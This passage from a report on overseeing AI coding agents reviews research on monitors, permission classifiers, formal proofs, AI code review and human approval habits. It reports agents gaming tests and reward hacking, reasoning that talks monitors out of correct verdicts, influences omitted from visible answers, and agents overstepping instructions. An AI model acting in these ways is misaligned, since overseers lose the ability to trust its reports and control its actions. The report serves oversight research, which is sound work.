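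Nothing crashes in this example. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) uses the term "logic bugs" for cases where software breaks the unwritten rules of how it should work, and reports that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, describes a more drastic case in which an agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store the data. It passed its tests. (A test that writes a record and immediately reads it back can succeed even if the record never reaches the disk.)

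Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers often write tests to confirm one particular change, and such tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been uncommon in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 of the problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution.

### What a machine-checked proof establishes

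A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, not just the ones a test tries. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. Anthropic turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program will finish normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof, and the core of Rocq, a proof-checking program,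 confirmed that each step followed from the definitions.

As with proof-carrying code, an overseer doesn't have to trust Claude for any of this, because Rocq rejects a proof with a faulty step. Nor does anyone have to read the proofs, which are very long. The Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), puts their length at about 180 million lines, and Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts it at a billion.

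The guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a computer. EconoTimes reports that the model covers one type of processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and programs that do one thing at a time. OpenNET adds that the model leaves out hardware faults and any code that a program loads from elsewhere when it starts. The statement also doesn't cover whether a library works as intended, so an image library that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy it.

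Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write for a company that does verification work, so they have an interest in stressing how much skill it takes. They identify two things a proof checker can't establish, one of which is whether the mathematical model matches the real program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd implements the Raft protocol, its answer closely matched the description in the original Raft paper. Claude's version passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Anthropic's project reduced this risk by proving statements about the compiled programs themselves, but still relied on a model of the processor and of Linux.

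The other question is whether the statement means what people intended. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI that had to translate a piece of deliberately wrong algebra into formal language. The algebra concluded that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. The AI's translation specified that x was a natural number (a whole number such as 1 or 2). No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the statement covered only cases that never occur, and in logic any such statement is true. A checker would accept a proof of it, and a person who saw only "proof verified" would conclude that 51 was correct. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement in ways like this.

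The letter-pair function shows how easily a proof of a reasonable-sounding statement can miss a fault. Someone could prove that, for any text of at least two letters, the function never crashes and no other pair in the text is more common than the one it returns. Both statements are true, and the function still breaks the rule about ties. Trying to prove that it returns the alphabetically first of the most common pairs would expose the fault, because that statement is false and has no proof. Similarly, a proof that the uninstall command deletes only chartkit's own files would have been correct but would not have helped the team with the invoicing script.

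Proofs give the overseer much less to read. Theorem's *lf-lean* argues that people can define once what counts as correct for a whole class of tasks, and leave machines to check every piece of code against that definition. But the definition then needs careful review. Lorica describes a compression program with a proof that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns the original. A compression program must have this property, but a program that left the data unchanged would have it too.

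Running programs can also help reviewers check effects. According to OpenNET, in the same project as the library proofs, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it matched a formal account of how Python behaves. The project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs in both this interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that behaved differently all involved known edge cases.

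## Tests of AI monitors with and without the agent's reasoning

An explanation may fail to help human reviewers because the explanation is poor or because the reviewers get tired and skip text. Researchers can separate these causes by testing monitors, which are AI models that judge another model's actions or reasoning. They can give a monitor a case with the agent's reasoning, then give a fresh copy of the monitor the same case without it. A consistent difference between the verdicts must come from the reasoning. A monitor also reads the last case as closely as the first. In Anthropic's permission experiment, the automated check's 89% block rate stayed steady through long sessions in which the human testers' rate fell.

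The results may not carry over to human overseers. An AI monitor can read a long log in seconds, while a developer may look only at the last screen of it, so information that helps the monitor could be useless to the developer. People may also know things that nobody tells the monitor, such as which teams share a server.

Monitors can also do worse than people who have the same material. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a jury of three OpenAI models graded other models' security analyses. The jury had the code, the analysis and a reference answer, but it marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, a model claimed that a program reserved too little memory for a piece of text. The jury accepted this claim, but two human graders rejected it because every function involved stops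 reading the text at the same point. On the analyses that both people graded, they agreed with each other moderately well, while the jury agreed only slightly with either of them.

### Private reasoning and explanations for the overseer

"The agent's reasoning" can mean several things. Li and colleagues distinguish the model's internal calculations, its raw chain of thought, a processed version of that chain such as a provider's summary, and the explanation in the agent's final report. A summary can drop the doubts and changes of mind in the original, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. The final explanation may be written more for clarity or persuasion than for accuracy.

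Most tests of monitors use something closer to the agent's raw chain of thought, which isn't written for the overseer. Human overseers mostly see summaries and final explanations, and the theory of cheap talk applies more directly to explanations the agent writes for them. Evidence that monitors benefit from private reasoning is therefore only weak evidence that overseers benefit from explanations.

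### Monitors that caught more cheating with the reasoning

A monitor that does well when given an agent's reasoning may not have needed it. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified which answers a model had changed after a hint from an authority, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well. To measure what the reasoning adds, researchers need to test the same monitor without it.

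*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors with and without the agent's reasoning on agents that cheated on computing tasks, such as configuring a server or training a model. Automated tests decided whether an agent had completed each task. The researchers told three commercial models to look for ways to pass the tests without doing the work as intended, and collected 3,632 runs in which the models succeeded. An overseer who relied on the test results would have accepted all of these runs.

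GPT-5.4 then acted as the monitor and gave each run a suspicion score. At a threshold that would flag 5% of honest runs, it caught 82% of the cheating when it was given the agent's reasoning, commands and outputs. It caught 62% when the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of cheating, and 44% when it was given only the commands and outputs.

Another common measure is the AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen bad run a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing at random gives 0.5. Here the AUC understates how much overseers lose without the reasoning. It fell only from 0.97 to 0.92, while the monitor's catch rate nearly halved at the low false alarm rate overseers need.

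The true gap might be smaller. The honest runs have the same average suspicion score, 0.1777, in all three comparisons, which suggests that the monitor scored them only once, with their reasoning. If so, the 44% comes from comparing cheating runs without reasoning to honest runs with it. A monitor that never saw reasoning might also give honest runs lower scores, and the researchers could then lower the threshold and catch more cheating.

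The researchers had also told the agents to cheat, so the agents had no reason to hide what they were doing, and their reasoning was probably franker than usual. But this test may be unusually relevant to human overseers. The makers of these models hide the original chain of thought, so the reasoning in these runs was probably the kind of commentary or summary that users see.

Seeing the agent's reasoning does not help every monitor. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies a test or score without doing the intended task. Removing the thinking text made one monitor worse and a much smaller one better.

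| Monitor | Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (Bercovich and colleagues) | Catch rate at 5% false alarms | 82% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 (Bercovich and colleagues) | AUC | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Qwen Flash (Quan and colleagues) | AUC | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, a small model (Quan and colleagues) | AUC | 0.78 | 0.85 |

The extra text may have distracted or persuaded the small model, and its AUC doesn't show which. Quan and colleagues also found that their four strongest monitors were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of agents using tools over many steps than on the other material. Those two datasets differ from the others in several ways, but they are the closest to what an overseer of agents has to judge.

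The arrangement of the evidence also matters. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, altered programs so that they no longer matched their written requirements but still passed their existing tests. One change replaced a score that required exact answers with one that accepted similar answers. They also used records of real sessions in which an agent made a decision that the user later objected to. In most settings, monitors identified these changes and decisions better when software had grouped the relevant evidence and linked each item to its source. No AI model did the grouping, so it added no new claims for the monitor to trust. Similar links helped people reject the fictional assistant Theta's wrong answers.

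### Reasoning that talked a monitor out of the right verdict

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, tested whether reading a model's reasoning can turn a monitor's correct verdict into a wrong one. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on behaviors such as complying with harmful requests or preferring a larger reward later to a smaller one now. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training went on, the model broke the principles more often and wrote justifications for doing so. In one case, it reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because angry readers would raise awareness and bring about change.

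The monitor was the original version of the same small model, and it judged whether each answer followed the principles. Howe and Carroll counted the cases in which it spotted a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. This count rose during training in all five settings. The reasoning misled a more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in at most 2 of about 60 cases, however long the training had lasted.

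Part of the small monitor's increase probably comes from the model breaking the rules more often, which gave the monitor more chances to be fooled. The count also excludes cases in which the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict, so it doesn't show whether the small monitor did worse overall. But the stronger monitor read the same justifications and was almost never fooled, so the monitor's ability mattered. However, a small model wrote those justifications, and a stronger model might write ones that fool the stronger monitor more often. Howe and Carroll point out that companies often use monitors smaller than the models they watch, to save time and money.

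This experiment tested private working text, not an explanation addressed to an overseer. In most of the settings, though, the prompt told the model to name the right response first and then work through the principles, which encourages it to defend that response. Howe and Carroll also note that such text can accurately record the model's reasoning and still mislead, because the model was reasoning toward a particular result. Even if an overseer could confirm that an agent's account was sincere, they would still have to check whether the argument was sound.

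Careful readers may be more like the stronger monitor. One of the two researchers rated how slanted 50 pieces of reasoning were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and came within one point of Gemini's rating for 46 of them. But developers who want to get on with the job usually aren't looking for slanted arguments, as that researcher was.

Information about results can mislead a monitor as well. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) tested eight monitors on 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions, asking whether the reasoning in each contained an error. When the monitors were also given the correct answer, with a warning that a correct answer doesn't prove the reasoning sound, they caught about 30 percentage points more of the flawed solutions that ended in a wrong answer. They did no better on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error,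 and may have done slightly worse.

The researchers then gave seven of the monitors false information. When they told the monitors that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they told them the truth, and 39 points lower than when the monitors had no answer to compare. When they told the monitors that a flawless solution's right answer was wrong, the share flagged rose by 58 points. In most of the newly flagged cases, the monitors blamed a particular step in the middle of the reasoning, although that step was correct.

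The students who rated a surgeon's thinking by whether the patient lived made a similar mistake. A passing test that doesn't cover the fault might also make unsound work look sound to a code reviewer, though Yeadon and colleagues did not test this. Their experiment suggests that a monitor should judge the reasoning before it receives the result, at least when the overseer wants the reasoning checked.

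### Influences that the text left out

A visible answer can be accurate but still omit something the private reasoning mentioned. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 openly available models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. For the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, Young searched both the private reasoning and the visible answer for words related to the hint.

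| Where the hint's keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Private reasoning and visible answer | 32.4% |
| Private reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

When the private reasoning mentioned the hint, the visible answer left it out 63% of the time. The share of cases with the hint only in the private reasoning ranged from 20% to 95% across models. The models mentioned deferring to a professor most often, doing so in both the private reasoning and the visible text for 59% of the affected answers. They less often mentioned information that someone had obtained improperly.

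This study directly compared private text with visible answers, so it is better evidence about what a user reads than the tests that gave monitors only the chain of thought. But the keywords included ordinary words such as "pattern" and "source", which a long piece of reasoning is more likely to contain by chance than a short answer. Some models would also have picked the wrong option without the hint. A short answer omits most of the reasoning behind it, so an omission is not always concealment. The 55.4% is a rough estimate of how much an overseer misses by reading only the answer, not of how often models deceive.

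Private reasoning can omit the real influence too. Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added an irrelevant detail to a request and selected the cases in which it changed a model's behaviour. For example, a user choosing a flight might mention in passing that people had criticised one airline's labour practices. In a matched version, the user told the model to act on the detail and hide that it had done so. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the reasoning and knew exactly which detail to look for. (For the Claude models it read only a summary.)

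When users told the model to hide the influence, the monitor detected it in 60% to 94% of cases, because the model tended to repeat the instruction in its reasoning. When the detail was only a passing remark, detection fell by 41 to 46 percentage points in two of the four kinds of task and by 11 points in a third. It hardly changed in the fourth.

Duzan and Stickland tried adding system prompts that a developer might write to keep a model on topic, such as telling it to concentrate on practical factors. On everyday choices such as the flight, detection of passing remarks dropped from 16% to 5% with an added prompt. The remarks still influenced the models, so the prompt apparently changed the stated reasoning more than the decision. Detection improved when a model had to combine several facts to see which option the remark counted against, but even then the monitor missed about half the cases.

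These results qualify an earlier, more optimistic finding. Duzan and Stickland report that *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan and colleagues, 2025), which they describe as the most extensive set of such tests, found leading reasoning models fairly easy to monitor. Its measure multiplies the catch rate by the share of harmless cases that the monitor correctly passes, so a monitor that catches 90% with 15% false alarms scores about 0.77. Duzan and Stickland put the overall score in that paper at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On their own four kinds of task, the scores with passing remarks were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81.

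Many agent mistakes are probably more like the passing remark than the secret instruction. The other team's invoicing script would probably not have appeared even in a complete record of the chartkit agent's reasoning.

A better monitor can't recover information missing from the text. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat because their training rewarded the wrong thing. They cheated on at least 59% of coding tasks and at least 93% of the other tasks. No monitor reading their reasoning scored above 0.34 on measures similar to Guan and colleagues'. Replacing a weak monitor with a much stronger one raised scores by only about 0.1 on average. On coding tasks, monitors did better when the reasoning included a draft of the solution, because a capable monitor could check the draft against the question.

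### What two automated permission checks read

Anthropic's classifier for automating approvals in Claude Code receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent can't sway it by claiming, for example, that the user had implicitly approved an action earlier. The classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions that could do damage, but file reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without it.

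Anthropic also removes each command's output and the agent's description of the command. It removes the outputs so that the classifier can't follow hostile instructions that a web page or file may contain. The classifier does read code that the agent wrote and is about to run. If the agent saves a script and then runs it with a harmless-looking command, the classifier judges what the script would do.

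Anthropic acknowledges that this design has a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job in a list or made it up. In the chartkit case, the classifier's input would include the request and the uninstall command, but not any earlier output that showed the package in a shared folder. It would also leave out the agent's words "in this project", a possible clue. Yet one danger Anthropic wants the classifier to stop is an agent honestly mistaking a shared resource for its own.

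A classifier that doesn't see the agent's words must still interpret the user's. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had written "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history stored in a repository. Anthropic tried to fix such errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

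OpenAI's Auto-review, by contrast, lets the reviewer read the agent's visible updates and the outputs of its commands. The reviewer can therefore see where a job number came from, but the agent's account of events can also influence the reviewer's decision. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewing to a separate agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. They report that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands the user had not authorised, but do not say whether the agent's explanations contributed.

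The published results don't show which design is better. OpenAI's reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's classifier stopped 83% of real cases of overstepping and 94.3% of 1,000 invented attempts to send private data elsewhere. Invented cases may be easier or harder than real ones, and each company wrote its own. A useful test would run one reviewer on the same actions with and without the agent's commentary, while keeping the command outputs the same. Anthropic's comparison did not keep the outputs the same.

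Both systems tell the agent why they refused an action, so that it can look for a safer method, and both stop the agent after repeated refusals. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex finds an acceptable alternative more than half the time. False alarms are therefore much less disruptive than they would be if every refusal interrupted a person, so the reviewer can be stricter.

### Replacing human code review

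In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents should also take over most review of finished code. Software teams review code to find defects, enforce a consistent style, share knowledge and keep everyone aware of changes. Monperrus thinks that agents can do all this at lower cost, and that developers at large companies now spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review.

Monperrus is especially critical of having agents write code and people review it. He argues that agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so a queue builds up and reviewers start to approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. Their approval then gives false assurance. He would have an independent agent review each change, and keep human approval for high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

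The experiments on human reviewers support much of Monperrus's criticism, but the weakness of human review doesn't show that agents are good enough to replace it. He presents no new experiment, and some of his main evidence is about how well agents write code. For example, he cites that they solve more than 80% of SWE-bench tasks, but the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests.

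For *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) chose 90 AI-written patches to Django, a framework for building websites, that had all passed SWE-bench's tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and a later check of the labels. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings. The reviewers could read the project and run code, but they did not see the stricter tests or anything said by the agent that wrote the patch.

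Every reviewer accepted at least 45% of the wrong patches, and the worst accepted 78%. They rejected between 6% and 20% of the correct ones. More effort helped all three models, although the improvement was less certain for Sonnet, the middle-sized one. Opus, the largest, gained almost nothing beyond medium effort. If one patch in six is wrong before review, about one in eleven is still wrong after Opus reviews them at high effort. That review costs about 12 cents a patch, which may be worth paying, but a team could not safely rely on it alone.

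The miss rates may be too high. An AI model judged that, for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. Nobody verified that judgement. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23 patches, or 35%. One of the researchers also develops a product that uses AI review, though these results would not help promote it.

Monperrus expects a single reviewer to miss defects, so he suggests using several agents and merging only what they all approve. He recognises that related models may have the same blind spots. In results from Shen and colleagues, Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches, and the much smaller Haiku at high effort rejected 27. If their misses had been unrelated, the two together would have rejected about 42. They rejected 34, because both models caught the same 22. Models from different companies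 might have fewer misses in common.

No people reviewed the same patches, so the study doesn't show that they would have done better. It does suggest that people could judge the defects an AI reviewer describes instead of reading every line. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, the AI reviewer described the defect in its comments but passed the patch anyway. In some of these cases, the reviewer may have been right that the request didn't cover the defect. A person who knew what the software was for could often decide that quickly from the comment, but not from a display that showed only "approved".

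## How people approve agents' work in practice

### Permission prompts in two coding tools

Users of coding agents approve almost every action they are asked about. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, approved 97.1% of requests in a one-week sample of command-line sessions.

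Many Claude Code users may well approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic infers from their approval rate of about 97%, but the rate alone can't show it. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 prompts are for harmful actions. A perfect reviewer would refuse 10 prompts, someone who never read them would refuse none, and Claude Code's users refuse about 30. Those 30 might include all 10 harmful actions or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same. To find out, somebody has to know which actions were harmful, as the vendor did when it planted one dangerous command in each tester's session.

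The approval rate also leaves out people who have arranged not to be asked. Kiro asked for permission before only 15.8% of tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command), so users refused roughly 5 of every 1,000 calls. Users started 13.4% of Kiro sessions with a setting that lets every tool run without a prompt. In Claude Code, 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. By June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run unasked, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules cover any program in a given language, such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

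These settings are better evidence about oversight than the 97% figure, because someone who approves prompts one at a time might be reading them, while the settings prevent prompts from appearing. But a developer might reasonably skip prompts when the agent works on a disposable copy, or might prefer to watch and step in. The Decoder reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Wu and colleagues cite usage data in which experienced users did this more often, but also interrupted the agent more often.

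### Rejected plans and the Waypoint study

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, 13 times the rate at which they reject permission prompts. This suggests that people examine an agent's stated intentions more closely than its individual actions. A plan is written in ordinary language before any work begins, and a user who has asked for one probably expects to discuss it. But rejecting a plan is the normal way to ask for a better one, so a rejection doesn't prove that the user found an error.

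In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) recorded what people ask for when they review plans. They also cite a deployment of a different agent in which engineers approved 82% of plans, so a rejection rate near 40% isn't universal. In their own experiment, 16 participants each planned two new features for an open-source bookmark manager, one with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex and the other with Waypoint. Waypoint displays the agent's assumptions, main decisions and success criteria separately, and lets the reviewer comment on each.

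| What the participant's request concerned | Ordinary plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, success criteria or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| What the software must do | 7 | 15 |
| How to implement it | 7 | 6 |
| A question about the plan | 11 | 17 |
| More detail | 3 | 8 |
| The plan's presentation | 12 | 7 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 8 | 2 |
| Endorsing part of the plan | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 54 | 83 |

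In the ordinary plan mode, only 7 of 54 requests corrected or added something the software had to do, while 12 were about the plan's presentation. If Claude Code's users are similar, many of the plans they reject are unclear or incomplete but not wrong. (Most of the 54 requests came as follow-up messages. Participants rejected a plan outright only three times.)

With Waypoint, participants asked for more tests and corrected more of the required behaviour. Reviewing and revising the plan took 18.0 minutes on average, including the agent's own revision time, compared with 8.2 minutes in the ordinary mode. Participants felt more in control and were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes. They did not do significantly better on a quiz about the project and the plan, but it had only three questions and could easily have failed to detect an improvement. Still,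 they became more willing to approve without measurably understanding more, which is a worry in any approval display. Felder and colleagues planted no errors in the plans, so the experiment doesn't show whether either display helps people stop a bad one.

The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans and checked whether they fulfilled 51 of the participants' requests that the plans had included. The agents fulfilled 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from the ordinary plans. Six of the seven failures with ordinary plans were tests, final checks or staged deliveries that the agents didn't carry out. The Waypoint agents had instructions to check off each criterion and record evidence for it, which may explain the gap better than the review does.

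Across both groups, agents left out 9 of 51 things that a person had asked for and the plan had included. One agent stopped after the server work and omitted the planned web and mobile changes. Its program still passed every test the researchers had written for the task, as did all the others, including 16 that agents had written without any plan. Someone who approved the plan and then looked only at those test results would not have known that part of the work was missing.

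Before building Waypoint, Felder and colleagues interviewed 10 software practitioners about how they review plans. Six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or just approved them. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work later or expected to inspect the result. Another practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the code line by line, while a third barely reviewed the code because the plan had already described it. Reading the code is safer, given how often agents departed from their plans in the experiment.

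Careful reading would not have fixed every problem they described. One plan relied on a connection that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was documented deep in another team's wiki. As with the shared chartkit folder, the agent's account left out a fact the agent had never found.

### Reviewers who approve more over time

Usage records from a single period can't show whether people become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub between January and July 2025. They wrote 11,429 reviews. The share that ended in approval rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last.

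The starting approval rate is low partly because a GitHub review doesn't have to give a verdict. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews contained only comments, and 11.2% requested changes. The rise is also smaller between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, while 28% became less so.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than justified trust. Their main evidence is that inline comments, which reviewers attach to particular lines of code, fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that reviewers who had merely gained trust would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before.

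But comments measure objections as well as attention. A careful reviewer has less to say about better code, and an approval comes with fewer complaints than a request for changes. The same pattern would therefore appear if reviewers' trust were justified. The median time between a pull request's arrival and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is also inconclusive because nobody knows how much of that time reviewers spent reading.

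The comparison with human code has a similar weakness. In January, reviewers approved agents' pull requests less often than people's in the same projects (30.7% against 37.8%). By June they approved agents' work 10 percentage points more often, so they had not simply become more lenient about all code. But better agents would also have produced this change, and all four main agents received updates during 2025.

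Two other findings point more towards a change in the reviewers. Among people who had reviewed more than one agent, approval rose by a similar amount for three different agents, although this rests on only 75 reviewer-agent pairs. And when the researchers tried to separate experience from the calendar date, experience predicted approval but the date did not. The two are hard to separate because they increase together for any one person, and the median reviewer had written only 17 reviews. Experience can also make approval more justified, since a developer might learn which tasks an agent does well and stop giving it the others.

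To decide between the explanations, researchers would need to know what share of the approved code later proved faulty, but Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. Reviewers were probably right to approve more if that share stayed level or fell, but they were letting more bad code through if it rose.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, September 2026), a follow-up, used the same reviews, so it can't independently confirm the rise in approval. It tested whether the comments reviewers still wrote had become vaguer, measuring vocabulary, predictability, references to code, and requests or questions in 10,104 comments. None of the four measures declined steadily, and the comments stayed about the same length. Although reviewers wrote fewer comments, these results are some evidence against the idea that they were reviewing only as a formality.

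Each reviewer's wording changed over time in its own direction. The follow-up treats this as a possible way to detect habituation, but people also move on to different code, which would change what they write about. The overall rise in approval was a quarter of a standard deviation, which the researchers call small. They again lacked data on defects.

### Vigilance, warnings and rare targets

Older research gives reason to expect habituation, although the pull-request data can't prove it. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth described how people watching for occasional faint signals missed more of them as a session went on, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. This effect fits the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers, but the testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so growing tiredness can't explain most of their misses.

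Vigilance experiments also differ from permission prompts in how long the signal lasts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in those experiments watched for brief signals, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the viewer moves on. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so an overseer always has the chance to read it but may not do so.

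Studies cited by Wu and colleagues have also found that people habituate to repeated warnings. In the related cry-wolf effect, people learn from false alarms that a warning usually means nothing. Permission prompts probably produce both effects, since they look alike and nearly always precede something harmless. Redesigning the prompts might reduce habituation, but it would not reduce the proportion of false alarms.

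A third effect is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises an experiment that Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

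People miss very rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items in luggage. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players seemed to adjust to how often each kind of item appeared, not just to how often they found anything. An overseer who regularly refuses suspicious network requests might still miss the first command that deletes a backup.

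The results of these experiments may not apply directly to overseeing agents. A dangerous command may look ordinary and so be harder to recognize than a knife in a suitcase. Overseers are also usually trying to finish another task. Both differences would tend to make them worse at spotting danger than the people in the experiments.

People missed some targets in these experiments because they answered too quickly, not because they failed to see them. In one set of searches, people who could correct their last answer caught many of their own mistakes. A short delay before a command runs would give overseers a similar chance to correct themselves, and would add little time to a task that takes an hour.

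### Harm in flagged sessions

Approval rates and comment counts are only indirect evidence about harm. Anthropic tried to measure harm directly in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

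On a severity scale from 0 to 10, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in which an automated check had approved the actions. Manual sessions also had a higher rate of unrequested harm at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

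This is the most direct comparison available from real use, but it doesn't show that the automated check cut serious harm by more than half. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 automatic ones, serious harm would be more common in automatic sessions, at about 7 per 10,000 compared with 6 for manual ones. Automatic sessions might well attract more flags because they run longer and contain more actions. The systems might also flag a session because the check had blocked something, which would add harmless sessions to the flagged automatic group.

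Users also chose their own mode at that time, because the automated check did not become the default until August. People who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, such as changing production systems. In that case, manual sessions would involve more harm even if both kinds of approval worked equally well.

The grading is also uncertain, because the model had to determine whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Anthropic's automated check often got this wrong by treating a vague request as permission. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have counted some actions the check wrongly approved as ones the user wanted. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention comparing the model's grades with human grades.

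The 6.3% figure for manual mode may partly reflect harmful actions that no person saw, because many users have rules that let whole classes of command run without a prompt. The figure describes manual mode as people actually use it, which is reasonable for Anthropic's decision about a default setting. It is weaker evidence of how well people judge the prompts they do see.

### What developers say about their own checking

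In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, careful code reviewers were hardly stricter about agents' actions than other developers. Of the careful reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among all respondents, the share who often approved a given type of action this way ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

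Developers in the survey who gave agents more freedom were no more likely to use safeguards, and they approved more actions without close review. This gives little support to the idea that some of the less careful review was sensible delegation by developers who had put the agent in a restricted environment.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear about more problems and approve more actions, but the association remained after the researchers allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. General awareness seems to help much less than telling reviewers to look for security problems just before they start, as Braz and colleagues did.

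Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and access to sensitive files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. The link could equally arise because careful developers are more likely to inspect diffs. The data are self-reported by volunteers, who may mean different things by "close review".

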